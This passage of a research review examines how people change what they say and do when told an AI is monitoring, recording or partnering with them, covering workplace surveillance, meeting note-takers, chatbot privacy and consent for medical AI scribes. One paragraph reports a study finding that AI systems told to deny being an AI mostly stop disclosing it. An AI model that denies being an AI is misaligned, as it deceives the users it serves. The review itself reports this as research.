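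But players in the ChatGPT experiment demanded very slightly more from the AI than from a human, and Treiman and colleagues found no significant difference between the two in either of their 2023 experiments. The ChatGPT result may depend on who got the money. ChatGPT was playing for a person who would keep the larger share, so an unfair offer from it still enriched someone at the player's expense. Treiman and colleagues suspect that the anonymous silhouettes in their experiments stirred too little feeling for the type of partner to matter.

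### Training an AI and playing against one

People became stricter about fairness when told they were training an AI, and generally less generous when told their partner was an AI. These effects are compatible. People training an AI were setting an example for a system that would go on to deal with others, so their choices had consequences beyond the game. People with an AI partner were deciding what they owed it, and many seem to feel that they owe an AI less, even when a human collects the money.

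The two kinds of notice have mostly been tested on different decisions, so their effects are hard to compare. Treiman and colleagues studied people who received offers, while the largest effects in the other experiments concerned giving, trusting and cooperating. A direct test would tell some proposers that their offers will train an AI, others that an AI will receive their offers, and a third group both. Many chatbot users are in the third group's position, because the system they are talking to may also learn from the conversation.

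All these games measure fairness and cooperation, not candor. The closest evidence on candor is a 2022 experiment by Cohn, Gesche and Maréchal, which Treiman and colleagues cite. People reported the results of their own coin tosses and cheated more when reporting to a machine than to a person. If a machine makes it easier to admit something embarrassing, it may also make it easier to lie for money, since in both cases nobody is there to disapprove.

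## Workers and chatbot users told that AI monitors them

Software may monitor workers all day, and their pay or promotion can depend on what it records, whereas players in the economic games met an AI for a few rounds and could lose only a little money. *Labor as Capital* (Cullen, Li and Li, 2025) surveyed 1,039 full-time American workers. Eighty-two percent said their employer tracked their productivity, and 70 percent said it monitored their communications. Fewer than half had received formal guidelines on what data the employer might collect or how it could use them. Many workers therefore know they are monitored but have not been told what their employer looks for or who sees the results.

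### An AI supervisor on a video call

*Algorithmic versus human surveillance leads to lower perceptions of autonomy* (Schlund and Zitek, 2024) reports four experiments on how people react when an AI, rather than a person, monitors and evaluates them. In Study 2, 157 students at an American university worked in groups on Zoom to think up themes for a theme park. The researchers told some students that a research assistant would monitor their work and others that an AI would. The "AI" was only a Zoom account named "AI Technology Feed". After three minutes, every group got a message that it wasn't producing enough ideas. Each student then spent five minutes alone inventing attractions for the park.

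Students who thought an AI was monitoring them came up with an average of 6.07 attractions, compared with 8.37 for those monitored by a person (d = −0.52). When the researchers invited feedback, 30.9 percent of the AI group criticized the monitoring, compared with 6.6 percent of the human-monitored group. One student called the AI's message inaccurate, saying they had been trying to write a lot.

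The comparison was flawed because the human assistant left the call and came back to deliver the message aloud, while the AI account stayed throughout and sent its message in writing. In Study 3, with 117 participants, both monitors stayed on the call as a name without video and sent written messages. The AI group still came up with fewer ideas (6.18 compared with 7.74, d = −0.43) and had a weaker sense of autonomy, meaning they felt more controlled and too closely watched (d = −0.70).

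Schlund and Zitek expected people who felt controlled to resist by complaining and working less. The results of Study 3 fit this for complaints but not for ideas, because adjusting for how controlled people felt barely changed the gap of about one and a half ideas. The AI may instead have distracted people, or they may have found its message too crude to act on.

The complaints are ambiguous too. In Study 3, seven of the 60 people in the AI group criticized the monitoring, and none of the 57 in the other group did. But criticizing a research assistant to the assistant's own colleagues is more awkward than criticizing software, so part of the gap may reflect how candid people were about the monitor rather than how much they disliked it.

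None of the experiments had an unmonitored group, so they can't show that AI monitoring makes people perform worse than no monitoring. The AI may have made little difference while the human monitor made students try harder, much as a human observer seems to have prompted hand cleaning in the São Paulo intensive care unit.

Study 1 asked 107 people to recall one real occasion when an AI had monitored and evaluated them and one when a person had. They remembered feeling less autonomous under the AI (2.81 compared with 3.32 on a 7-point scale) and more inclined to criticize, avoid or "game" the monitoring (3.54 compared with 2.93). The two occasions may also have differed in other ways, since someone might have compared exam-proctoring software with a kind boss.

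Schlund and Zitek think people expect software to miss the context of what they do, so they feel they must behave in a way it can't misread. They quote a student who had taken exams monitored by such software: "I try to become like a mannequin during tests now." She was trying to avoid what she imagined the AI would flag. The job applicants studied by Goergen and colleagues similarly adjusted to what they imagined it would reward. Van Zoonen, von Bonsdorff and van der Heijden (*Algorithmic surveillance and workers’ compliance*, 2025) also argue that this loss of context affects whether online workers comply with monitoring or resist it.

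Schlund and Zitek ran their experiments before most people had used a chatbot based on a language model. People who have seen ChatGPT follow a long, rambling explanation may be more likely to think that an AI can take circumstances into account. That could make AI monitoring feel less constraining, or more constraining if they conclude that it now understands everything they write.

### What monitoring does over a career

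*The impact of electronic monitoring on employees’ job satisfaction* (Siegel, König and Lazar, 2022) combined 70 samples from 63 studies of electronic monitoring. Monitored people were slightly less satisfied with their jobs (a correlation of −0.10, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 means no relationship) and slightly more stressed (0.11). Their performance was no better or worse (−0.01).

The links with satisfaction and stress are weak, but Siegel and colleagues argue that a small daily effect may still matter to someone monitored for many years. Monitored people also showed slightly more counterproductive behavior (0.09), such as working less than agreed or wasting the employer's resources, even though employers often introduce monitoring to prevent such behavior.

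The correlation between monitoring and stress was 0.00 in laboratory studies and 0.16 in workplace studies. Five minutes in a laboratory may be too short to cause lasting stress. But almost all the workplace studies compared jobs that already differed in other ways, and many took place in call centers, where the work is stressful anyway. The stress in those studies may therefore not come from the monitoring. Half of the studies date from 2009 or earlier, so most tested cameras, call recording and keystroke counters rather than AI.

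Monitoring may have no effect on performance partly because workers find ways around it. The psychologist Daniel Ravid, who led another meta-analysis, told Scientific American that "people are incredibly creative and adaptable" when their freedom is threatened. The magazine gives the example of an employee who taps the keyboard now and then while reading a book at lunch. Where people do this, the employer's records overstate activity, and a manager who sees the numbers rise after giving notice of monitoring can't tell how much of the increase is work.

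In Ravid, White and colleagues' *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers*, employees had more positive attitudes where monitoring was more transparent and less invasive. This supports giving notice, but employers who explain their monitoring may also treat their staff better in other ways, which would improve attitudes on its own.

### Monitoring to help and monitoring to catch

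In Study 4, Schlund and Zitek varied the purpose of the monitoring as well as the monitor. They asked 814 people to imagine selling products by phone for a company that analyzed a sample of their calls. An AI or a human would analyze them, either to evaluate their performance or to give them feedback to help them develop. The table shows the average answers on scales from 1 to 7.

| | AI, to evaluate | Human, to evaluate | AI, to help | Human, to help |
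|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sense of autonomy | 2.49 | 2.85 | 3.18 | 3.03 |
| Intention to quit | 5.20 | 4.92 | 4.34 | 4.55 |

When the stated purpose of monitoring was evaluation, people felt less autonomous under the AI than under a human. They also reported a greater intention to quit, though that difference fell just short of statistical significance. When the purpose was help, the AI did no worse than the human on either measure. Changing the purpose from evaluation to help raised the sense of autonomy under the AI by 0.69 points, while replacing the AI evaluator with a human one raised it by only 0.36.

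A machine may even have an advantage as a helper because it doesn't think less of the person it corrects. Raveendhran and Fast (2021) proposed that people find tracking less unpleasant when they believe no human is observing them. According to Schlund and Zitek, Raveendhran and Fast's participants accepted devices such as smart badges more readily when the feedback came from software than when it came from a person. This fits the openness that some people show toward AI interviewers, and it suggests that the two sets of results conflict largely because the monitoring served different purposes. Employees who expect advice may prefer that nobody sees their mistakes, while those who expect punishment want someone who will listen to their excuses.

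The evidence from workplaces is less clear. Ethical Systems' *Workplace Surveillance*, a summary of research, reports that monitoring harms job satisfaction more when employers use it to punish. Siegel and colleagues couldn't compare monitoring meant to help employees with other monitoring on satisfaction or stress, because they found too few studies of it. They found that monitoring was associated with lower satisfaction when the system gave employees feedback (−0.31) than when it didn't (−0.10), and with more stress (0.27 compared with −0.02). Performance targets also seemed to make satisfaction worse.

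Feedback should have helped if people just wanted to learn from their records. Perhaps much of it told employees that they were too slow, which is closer to evaluation than to advice. Participants in Study 4 only had to imagine a company that kept to its stated purpose. An employee who gets tips from a call-analysis system may reasonably wonder whether her manager will also use those calls to decide on layoffs. Schlund and Zitek warn that employers could face a severe backlash if they call monitoring developmental and then use it to evaluate people.

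### Workers who learn that their records can train AI

Monitoring data may also be used to train AI, which employees rarely hear about. For example, recordings of a good salesperson's calls can train an AI to sell in the same way. To test how workers react to learning this, Cullen and colleagues showed a random half of their sample a two-minute video explaining that AI systems can learn to do people's jobs from monitoring data. The other half saw a similar video about what AI can do at work, without the part about workers' data. Any difference between the groups should therefore come from learning where AI gets its skills rather than what it can do.

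Workers who had seen the first video were less willing to record a demonstration of their skills, document their work in detail, accept extra monitoring, or hand over work-related material from their personal messages and AI chats. An index of unwillingness combining these answers rose by 35 percent in relative terms, so if 20 percent of workers had been unwilling before, about 27 percent would be unwilling afterwards. The informed workers were also more likely to say they would slow down or avoid monitored systems, but that difference was not statistically significant.

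These are all statements about what people would do. To get closer to behavior, Cullen and colleagues asked workers for permission to use their answers to the survey to develop an AI that fills in surveys. The workers had something at stake, because they all earned money from surveys. Almost everyone agreed, and the informed group was only about 3 percent less willing, a marginally significant difference. So the notice changed actual consent much less than it changed stated intentions. But workers give away much less in one survey than they would by sharing the tricks of a trade learned over ten years.

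Cullen and colleagues also built a mathematical model of why withholding information could be rational. A firm hires workers in two periods, and what they reveal in the first trains an AI that the firm can use in the second. The better the AI, the less the firm loses if a worker leaves, so the less it has to pay. Workers who don't know this share everything and earn less later, while those who do know withhold some information, which lowers output now and makes the AI worse. Under some conditions the firm ends up poorer too, and would gain by promising never to train AI on its workers' data.

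In the model, giving each worker the right to sell their own data removes their reason to withhold it. But if colleagues have similar knowledge, the firm needs only some of them to sell, and the others lose bargaining power. Workers do better if they own the data together. The model assumes that workers foresee all this, which is a strong assumption because, before seeing the video, only 17 percent of the sample correctly answered both questions about why experts' data matter for AI.

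Treiman and colleagues' volunteers gave up money to teach an AI to be fair, whereas these workers wanted to teach AI less. A fair AI was no threat to the volunteers, but an AI that learns a worker's job may replace that worker.

*Creating AI Coworkers* (Cullen and Perez-Truglia, 2026) describes a registered field experiment that should give better evidence. A large consulting firm is inviting about 5,000 employees to train AI agents on their own expertise, and the researchers will see who signs up. Half of the employees can earn recognition and career advancement from the agents they create. Everyone invited knows that they would be training an AI, so the experiment will test whether a reward overcomes employees' reluctance to do so, but not whether notice causes that reluctance. The researchers have not yet reported results.

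### Meetings with an AI note-taker

The AI note-takers that transcribe meetings monitor people more casually. Often a colleague switches one on, and it appears as another name in the list of participants. There is little evidence on what people then stop saying. ASAE's *Global Effects of Recording Online Meetings* (2026), an article from an American organization for people who run associations, says that some qualitative studies suggest recording has a "chilling" effect. It also notes that video calls disrupt turn-taking and make people monitor themselves more even without recording, so people may be quiet in an online meeting for reasons unrelated to the recorder.

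*AutoMeet* (2025), a trial of automated meeting minutes in automotive engineering, included a survey of 41 people. Most would agree to being recorded if the company deleted the recordings after processing and used them for nothing else. Asked for reasons against recording, 12 mentioned personal or confidential data, and four said that it inhibits open discussion and blocks creative ideas. Four responses are too few to show how common this effect is, but they suggest that recording could discourage people from sharing tentative ideas as well as confidential information. An engineer may not want a permanent record of a bad idea, even if nobody would punish her for it.

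People may also say less in these meetings out of convenience. In *The Fabricated Front* (2026), a project lead at a software company says that colleagues are sometimes "less involved because they know they can rely on the AI" for the notes. Some skip the meetings, which leaves fewer people to challenge the AI's version of what happened. A researcher who measured only how much people spoke could not tell whether they feared the note-taker or relied on it.

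Read AI, which sells an AI meeting assistant, takes the opposite view in its press release *With AI in Meetings, Women Speak Up 9% More Than Men* (2026). It reports that in meetings with AI present, women spoke 9 percent more than men relative to their share of participants. But that figure compares women with men inside recorded meetings, and women may speak just as much when no AI is present. A company could test this by turning on the note-taker in a random half of its regular meetings and, in all of them, logging only who spoke and for how long.

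Some people are not careful enough about what they say around AI note-takers. Fortune's *AI notetakers are creating HR nightmares* (2026) describes meetings in which employees leave the call while their AI assistant stays, records the gossip about them and emails the transcript to the whole team. *When AI Joins the Meeting* (2026), an article by the law firm Clifford Chance, mentions an American case about allegedly discriminatory remarks that a note-taker recorded and circulated after a participant had left. The speakers had presumably seen the software in the meeting, but they still seem to have judged their audience by which people remained on the call.

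An incident like this probably makes a team more guarded afterwards. If so, caution would grow with experience rather than fade. *I, Robot?* (2025) describes something similar. A researcher logged their own speech for seven months to build a personalized AI communication aid, and during the first two weeks they increasingly avoided words, phrases and tones they would normally use. This is one person's diary, and the researcher had a special reason to choose words carefully because they knew the recordings would teach an AI to talk like them. Still, therapy clients reported getting used to a tape recorder within about two weeks.

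### Chilling effects on the internet

An employee who keeps a bad idea to herself because of a note-taker may only want to avoid embarrassment, a milder motive than the fear behind a chilling effect. The best-known evidence of chilling effects comes from June 2013, when Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency, revealed how much internet traffic the agency was collecting.

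The legal scholar Jonathon Penney compared views of 48 terrorism-related Wikipedia articles before and after the 2013 Snowden leaks. In 2016 he reported that views dropped at once and that the longer-term trend also changed. He interpreted the drop as a chilling effect, because reading an encyclopedia article about terrorism is legal. Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker found that, after the leaks, people also did fewer Google searches for terms that raters had judged likely to get someone into trouble with the American government.

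The main objection is that everyone heard the news at the same time, so there is no comparison group. Interest in terrorism also rises and falls with events. The Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013, for example, could have raised readership just before the leaks, and some drop would then have followed anyway. Comparing riskier with safer search terms partly answers this objection, because a general change in Google use should affect both, but it doesn't rule out a loss of interest in the riskier subjects themselves.

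Totals also can't show who stopped reading, or why. Some people may have moved their reading or their sensitive conversations somewhere they thought was more private. The leaks also differ from an ordinary notice because they were front-page news for weeks and revealed a secret program run by a government that can arrest people. A notice from an employer or a website is usually a paragraph that people agree to and forget.

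### What chatbot companies tell their users

Chatbot companies give most of their notice in that forgettable form. In 2025, Google warned users on the privacy page for its Gemini chatbot not to enter confidential information they wouldn't want a reviewer to see. It said it could keep human-reviewed chats for up to three years. A user who read this would know that a person might read the conversation, but not whether anyone would.

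In an August 2025 blog post, OpenAI explained when it might refer users to the police. When its systems detected someone planning to harm others, they passed the conversation to a small team of human reviewers, who could ban the account. If they found an imminent threat of serious physical harm to another person, OpenAI might refer the case to the police. It said it was not referring cases of self-harm, out of respect for users' privacy.

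That policy combines monitoring meant to help people and monitoring meant to catch them in one system. Under the policy, a user who is thinking about suicide would not be referred to the police. But she can rely on that only if she has read the post, remembers which cases are referred and trusts the company not to change this. If she remembers only that ChatGPT can report people, she may not mention the suicidal thoughts the system could help with. It is unknown whether this happens often, and opinion surveys about privacy couldn't answer the question.

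### What people tell chatbots anyway

Users reveal a good deal despite such notices. Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), in *Bowling with ChatGPT*, paid 300 people in the United States and four European countries to request their ChatGPT histories from OpenAI and donate them. The histories held about 138,000 conversations from December 2022 to January 2026. Thirty-five percent of these contained personal data, most commonly about location, family and friends, and health. By mid-2025, most participants were revealing some personal data, and the kinds of data had become more varied.

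People had written nearly all of this before they knew that researchers would read it, so the study itself can hardly have made them careful. But the figure relies on the legal definition of personal data, which is broad enough to include the name of the user's town. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, found the data, and its labels were accurate 79 percent of the time in a sample that people checked. The donors were also willing to sell their chat histories for a few dollars. More private users would have declined, and may reveal less.

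The 35 percent shows that general notice doesn't stop people from revealing personal things. The study had no group without notice, so it can't show how much they would have revealed otherwise. Privacy policies may be preventing many more disclosures. The rise over time suggests that any caution weakens as people get used to a chatbot, although ChatGPT also became more useful for personal problems during that period.

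Karnam and colleagues compared donated chat histories with WildChat, a public collection of chats from a service whose users knew from a more prominent notice that their conversations would be shared. Conversations averaged 2.6 exchanges among 300 of WildChat's heaviest users, compared with 6.0 in the donated histories. The researchers argue that an observer effect may have altered the WildChat conversations. That is possible, but WildChat's users also chose a different service, perhaps for quick tasks, and short conversations aren't necessarily guarded.

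Interviews may help explain why notice changes so little. Cao, Laabadli and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes*, interviewed 21 Americans who had felt empathy from a chatbot. Some raised privacy concerns before the researchers mentioned privacy. One said that "you don't really know who's behind it" and contrasted chatbots with doctors, who are legally required to keep secrets. Yet most participants had taken no steps to protect their privacy in these conversations, and almost all said they shared more when the chatbot seemed empathic. Some had told a chatbot about grief or trauma.

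People's privacy worries may not come up while they are confiding in a chatbot, because the privacy notice appears when they open an account and the chatbot's sympathy comes in the middle of a conversation, such as one about a dead parent. A few participants switched from talking to typing because they found it too easy to let something slip when speaking. The interviews only included people who had experienced a chatbot as empathic, so they leave out anyone who was too wary to try confiding in one.

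There is little direct evidence on how notice affects chatbot users, because neither the donated histories nor the interviews compare users who received a notice with similar users who did not. An experiment could remind a random half of users, just before they ask about their health, that an employee may read the chat, and then count the personal details in both groups' questions. Gratch and colleagues did something similar when they told some interviewees that a colleague was listening. A reminder at that moment would probably have more effect than a policy accepted months earlier, but it could also discourage people from mentioning a symptom they should ask about.

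One participant interviewed by Cao and colleagues shares fewer deeply personal details with ChatGPT because he assumes that the company will use his chats for training and that they "might get read." He said he would probably share more with Flourish, a chatbot he saw as empathic, because he would expect its makers to put users' security first. He was guessing at their data practices from the chatbot's apparent purpose.

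## How notice and consent are designed

When a notice leaves something out, people guess, like the user who assumed that the makers of an empathic chatbot would also protect his data. Designers choose when to notify people, how much to tell them and what happens if they do nothing. They also choose whether people can exclude a subject, pause the recording, edit the transcript or withdraw consent later. There is some evidence on how these choices affect whether people agree, and less on how they affect candor.

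### Timing and reminders

Patients want to hear about an AI scribe early. In *Patient perspective on AI scribes*, Baum (2026) reports that 57 percent preferred to be told in person and 45 percent would accept an email. Early notice gives people time to look into the software. Quinn had asked her therapist for that time before she noticed the iPad recording her.

Asking later may get more people to agree, however. Ko and Goebert (2011), in *Factors Influencing Consent to Having Videotaped Mental Health Sessions*, reviewed 27 studies, only four of them in mental health. To raise the consent rate, they recommended building a relationship with patients before asking to videotape them. This might work because patients trust a therapist they know, or because they find it harder to refuse one.

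A clinic can send the information ahead and ask for a decision in person. TechTarget's *How to request patient consent for using ambient listening* summarizes similar advice from Lawrence and colleagues, who ran the New York study. They suggest a message before the visit, a conversation with staff at check-in, and a short reminder in the exam room that the patient can still refuse.

Reminders may make people more careful about what they say. Therapy clients say they forget the recorder after a few sessions, and a reminder at every session would make them think of it again. Their consent would be better informed, but they might speak less freely.

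People can stop reading reminders when they see too many. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) call this "banner blindness." For chatbots and other AI that people interact with directly, the guidelines treat one prominent notice before the first interaction as enough in most cases. They recommend periodic reminders for riskier uses, such as AI companions, health advice and conversations with people in distress.

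These are also the conversations in which people reveal the most. But a reminder that the listener is a machine may not make them more guarded, since participants in the experiment by Gratch and colleagues feared judgment less when they believed they were talking to a computer. A reminder that employees may read the chat would be more likely to make people guarded.

Another option is for an AI to identify itself whenever someone asks. In *Disclosure by Design*, Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues (2026) argue for this because companies that build products on a model can leave out a label, and users can stop noticing it. The text and voice systems they tested often identified themselves in ordinary use, but much less often when playing a character. Instructions to deny being an AI could almost eliminate these disclosures. This kind of notice doesn't interrupt people who aren't wondering, but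 it only helps those who suspect they are talking to an AI.

### How much to say

Which facts a notice adds probably matters more than how many it adds. In New York, the longer notice cut agreement from 81.6 to 55.3 percent, but Ko and Goebert recommend explaining a recording's specific purpose and its value for teaching in order to raise agreement. Patients have a reason to agree if they hear that a recording will help train therapists, and a reason to refuse if they hear that a company will store it.

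This gives clinics an incentive to mention only the encouraging facts. In Baum's sample script, the doctor explains that the AI lets them listen more and type less, and ends by offering, "If not, I can turn it off and take notes manually." This is a good way to ask because it names a workable alternative and doesn't require the patient to give a reason.

The same script has the doctor say that "the AI only records medical details we discuss." That is misleading, because scribes typically record the whole conversation and then leave the small talk out of the note. The claim could lead a patient to mention a relative's arrest in small talk because she thinks the software won't record it.

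The Markup's *Your medical provider might be recording your mental health care visits* describes a dispute at Kaiser Permanente over what clinicians can tell patients. Kaiser requires clinicians to get consent before using Abridge, its AI scribe. Several clinicians said the consent process doesn't explain how long Kaiser keeps the recordings, where it stores them or who has access, partly because Kaiser hasn't told the clinicians. Ilana Marcucci-Morris, a social worker on a bargaining committee, recalled managers answering such questions with "We are compliant. That's it."

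Kaiser told the reporters that it stores recordings for no more than 14 days, does not use the data to train AI models, and records no one without their knowledge and consent. A clinician could tell a patient this in ten seconds. Marcucci-Morris represents staff in disputes with Kaiser, so her account is one side of the story, but Kaiser could probably have resolved part of the complaint by giving clinicians the same answers it gave the press.

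Marcucci-Morris also objects to how clinicians present the tool. She says patients often hear that it reduces doctors' burnout and gives doctors more time with their families, so patients feel guilty about refusing. Guilt may explain some of the near-unanimous agreement reported at Kaiser, and patients who agree for that reason may still hold back during the visit.

### Defaults

A default determines what happens when people do nothing. In June 2026, SimplePractice changed the default for its AI note-taker. According to ClearHealthCosts, the company keeps no transcripts from therapists who used the tool before June 16 unless they opt in. It keeps de-identified transcripts from therapists who started on or after that date unless they opt out. Therapists can opt out entirely, for one client, or for one session.

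This default is in the therapist's settings, so a client may never learn that there was a choice. SimplePractice offers therapists a guide and a sample consent form to share with clients, but a therapist who hasn't noticed the setting has no reason to use them. The Psychotherapy Action Network, an advocacy group, objects that companies can sometimes re-identify such data and that clients may not understand how it contributes to commercial products. SimplePractice says it doesn't sell transcripts or share them with third parties, and that it uses them to improve the instructions its software follows when drafting notes.

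The change could also show how much a default matters. If SimplePractice keeps transcripts from most of its new users and hardly any of its older ones, the default probably explains most of the gap, because therapists' views on privacy are unlikely to have changed that much within weeks.

Staff can turn an opt-in system into an opt-out one by the way they talk. *How Should We Think About Ambient Listening and Transcription Technologies* (Gerke and Simon, 2025) describes a hypothetical patient who wants to ask a new doctor whether cannabis and psychedelic mushrooms are causing some symptoms. The patient doesn't want this recorded and refuses the scribe on the consent form. An assistant then remarks that "most patients consent," and the doctor explains that he relies on the tool and asks whether the patient has a specific concern. The patient gives in, and when the doctor later asks whether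 there are any other questions, the patient says no.

The clinic would record this visit as a success because the patient consented, the scribe worked, and the doctor finished on time. Only the patient knows that they never asked the drug question, and that they might have if the doctor had accepted their refusal.

When Ligia Pacheco, a psychiatric social worker at Kaiser, was a patient there, her doctor told her he would be using an AI scribe but didn't ask her permission. She refused after a moment and he stopped the recording, but she sensed his discomfort and later changed doctors.

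### Excluding a subject

Many people accept being recorded on some subjects but not others, as the New York survey and the refusals in Martin and Martin's family practice suggest. Lawrence and colleagues propose letting patients accept the scribe for some visits and refuse it for others.

Letting patients choose at each visit whether to use the scribe doesn't help someone who raises a sensitive matter at the end of a checkup. Another of Baum's scripts offers to turn the scribe off "at any time," which would have suited the patient in Gerke and Simon's case. But a patient who asks for a pause reveals that something sensitive is coming, and some will keep quiet instead. Doctors could avoid this by switching the scribe off for every patient before asking about drugs, sex or mental health.

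Pausing the recording only stops the audio from being captured, and the doctor may still type the information into the chart afterwards. Adriana Webb, a social worker at Kaiser, told The Markup that many of her patients with diagnoses such as HIV don't want those diagnoses in their charts at all. A pause button won't reassure these patients unless the doctor also explains what will go into the note.

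### Editing the transcript afterwards

Another kind of control lets people edit what they told a research chatbot before a researcher reads it. *Disclose with Care* tested this with 188 American adults recruited online. A chatbot interviewed them about using AI in job interviews, a mildly sensitive subject because some had hidden it from employers. The questions began with education and current job, then moved to nervous moments, whether using AI in interviews is appropriate, and hidden use.

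The researchers randomly assigned participants to three groups. The first group submitted the interview transcript unchanged. The second could edit anything in it. The third could too, and an AI underlined details that might identify them, such as names, schools and dates. For each detail, the AI suggested a placeholder, such as "[NAME1]", or a vaguer phrase, such as "young adult" for "18 years old." Participants could accept or ignore each suggestion. Both editing groups knew before the interview that they could edit the transcript.

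| | No editing | Free editing | AI-aided editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 66 | 62 | 60 |
| Identifying details per submitted message | 0.247 | 0.259 | 0.107 |
| Answer quality, from 0 to 8 | 4.92 | 5.24 | 4.95 |
| Average words per message | 17.7 | 18.5 | 17.5 |

The AI-aided group removed 41.2 percent of its identifying details, while the free-editing group increased its own by 2.6 percent. People in the free-editing group mostly fixed typos or added to their answers. In the AI-aided group, 41 of the 60 participants used the suggestions at least once.

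The quality score multiplies ratings of relevance, clarity and specificity, each from 0 to 2. A language model rated the answers, and its ratings agreed substantially with those of human raters on a test set. The researchers report no significant difference in quality between free editing, AI-aided editing and no editing. The confidence intervals suggest that free editing may have done slightly better than the other two, which would make sense if people used it to complete their answers.

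Participants mostly removed facts about who they were and left in what they had done. In the AI-aided group, they edited 47.6 percent of their messages about education, but at most 2.3 percent in the last three groups of questions, which included hidden AI use. A researcher reading the transcripts might not learn which university a participant attended, but would still see what the participant admitted to. This is good for research, but it wouldn't carry over to a clinic, where the doctor already knows who the patient is, so a patient would have to remove the admission itself to protect herself.

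The comparison of submitted transcripts probably overstates the effect of editing. If the AI-aided group ended with 0.107 details per message after removing 41.2 percent, it must have started with about 0.18, compared with about 0.25 in the free-editing group. That difference could be chance, but the AI-aided participants also knew in advance that an AI would check their transcripts for privacy problems, which may have made them more careful from the start.

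Participants could also choose whether to give the researchers their original transcripts along with the edited ones, and they would be paid in full if they refused. All of them agreed, including people who had just replaced the name of their school with a placeholder. They may have trusted the researchers, but some may have made the edits only because the software suggested them. The researchers think defaults explain much of the result, since people tend to leave a transcript alone until a suggestion makes it easy to change.

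The experiment found little evidence that the promise of editing makes people more open. Answers were about the same length in all three groups, and participants were about equally comfortable sharing personal information. But participants had not yet tried the editing tool when they answered, and the effect might be larger for medical or criminal matters, or in a second interview. The two editing groups felt about equally in control of their privacy, although only one had removed much, so a control that people rarely use may reassure them without protecting them.

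### Deletion, withdrawal and limits on use

Promising to delete recordings seems to make people more willing to agree, as answers to the *AutoMeet* survey suggest, though it did not reassure the family doctor's patient who still wanted the scribe off. Gerke and Simon point out that once a recording is deleted, a doctor who finds an odd sentence in the note a month later can only check it against memory.

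Withdrawing consent has less effect the more thoroughly a company has anonymized the record. If a therapist opts out of SimplePractice's retention, the company deletes each transcript when the therapist signs the note or after seven days, whichever comes first. If the therapist doesn't opt out, the company keeps the transcript but removes 18 kinds of identifying information and cuts the link to the client. This protects the client, but the company presumably can't find her transcript if she changes her mind a year later.

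People may care more about limits on how a record is used than about how long it is kept. In the survey that Taheri and colleagues cite, far fewer people preferred an AI to read their sensitive documents if a technology company would receive the images. American privacy law offers limited help here, because HIPAA does not cover data once a clinic has properly de-identified it.

Courts can enforce the limits people agreed to. Gerke and Simon describe *US v Hollern*, in which a chiropractor's patients had signed forms that allowed recording for medical purposes. He used the recordings to coach other chiropractors in persuading patients to commit to long courses of treatment, preferably paid for in advance. A court convicted him under the federal wiretap law despite the forms.

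### American law and the lawsuits

Illinois has the most specific law on AI in therapy, the *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* (Illinois General Assembly, 2025), which took effect on August 1, 2025. A therapist who records or transcribes a session and uses AI to help with the notes must tell the client in writing that AI will be used and for what specific purpose. The client must then agree in writing and can revoke the agreement. Accepting general terms of use that mention AI among other things doesn't count as agreement, and neither does closing a pop-up. The state can impose fines of up to $10,000 per violation.

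The act is stricter about defaults than about what a notice must say. A therapist can meet its notice requirement without mentioning who stores the transcript, how long it is kept, or what happens to existing recordings when a client revokes consent. Its definition of a licensed professional excludes physicians, so the act appears not to cover a psychiatrist's AI scribe. The act forbids therapists to let AI detect emotions or mental states, which would probably rule out the lie detector that King and colleagues asked clinicians to imagine.

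Doctors elsewhere may have no general duty to tell patients about an AI scribe. Gerke and Simon explain that informed consent law usually applies to treatments and procedures, and a documentation tool is unlikely to be either. Recording laws fill part of this gap. Federal law generally allows a participant to record a conversation without the others' consent, but some states, including California, generally require everyone's consent.

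Several lawsuits rely on those recording laws. Becker's Hospital Review's *Patient sues Sharp HealthCare over ambient AI use* describes a proposed class action filed in San Diego in late November 2025. The plaintiff says a clinic recorded his July appointment with Abridge and that he learned of it only from his medical notes. A news report carried by ArcaMax names him as Jose Saucedo and says the suit cites damages of $5,000 per violation under the state penal code. Sharp declined to comment on pending litigation.

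The suit also alleges that Sharp's records falsely stated that patients had consented (de Marco, 2025, *Lawsuit claims Sharp HealthCare secretly recorded exam room conversations without patient consent*). If software or staff routinely add a line about consent, researchers can't use medical records to find out how many patients agreed.

A second suit is about how clear a notice must be. TechTarget's *Sutter Health, MemorialCare face class action lawsuit over AI scribe use* reports that patients sued the two California health systems in federal court on April 8, 2026, also over their use of Abridge. The patients say they did not get "clear notice" that an AI platform would record their conversations, according to Ars Technica's *Californians sue over AI tool that records doctor visits* (2026). Judges might disagree about whether a sign in the waiting room is clear enough.

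Meeting note-takers raise a further problem because the person who switches one on can't consent for everyone else. Otter.ai, the maker of one, faces a class action on this point. *Some Claims Dismissed In Class Action Case Against Otter.ai Over Privacy Concerns* (Mealey's, 2026) reports that in August a federal judge in California dismissed the claim of unauthorized computer access, and some plaintiffs' claims that they could reasonably expect privacy. The judge let the claims about real-time interception, third-party eavesdropping and the collection of biometric voice data go ahead, without deciding whether Otter.ai broke the law.

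### Hiring rules and the EU AI Act

Two American hiring laws require more explanation than the Illinois therapy law. Under the Artificial Intelligence Video Interview Act, which Illinois passed in 2019, employers who use AI to analyze video interviews must tell applicants beforehand, explain how the AI works and what general characteristics it evaluates, and get their consent. New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021 requires employers that use automated hiring tools to notify candidates at least ten business days before using them and list the qualifications and characteristics the tools will assess.

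Lakhiwal and colleagues' experiments support this approach, because applicants made up less when the notice of AI assessment also explained the criteria. Employers who follow these rules carefully may get more honest applications. Applicants might still adjust their answers to fit the criteria, as Goergen and colleagues found when they changed what people thought an algorithm valued.

Since August 2, 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required companies that provide chatbots, voice agents and other interactive AI to design them so that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. An AI job interviewer therefore has to identify itself as an AI. Under the European Commission's non-binding guidelines, neither a line in the terms and conditions nor a vague label such as "assistant" is enough.

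AI scribes and note-takers that only transcribe fall outside this duty because they don't converse with people, and the guidelines give transcription tools as an example. Data protection law still applies to them, but the EU's best-known rule about telling people that an AI is present doesn't cover the kind of AI most often used in private conversations. This gap exists because the rule's stated purpose is to help people judge an AI's output and avoid relying on it too much, so it focuses much less on what people reveal to AI.

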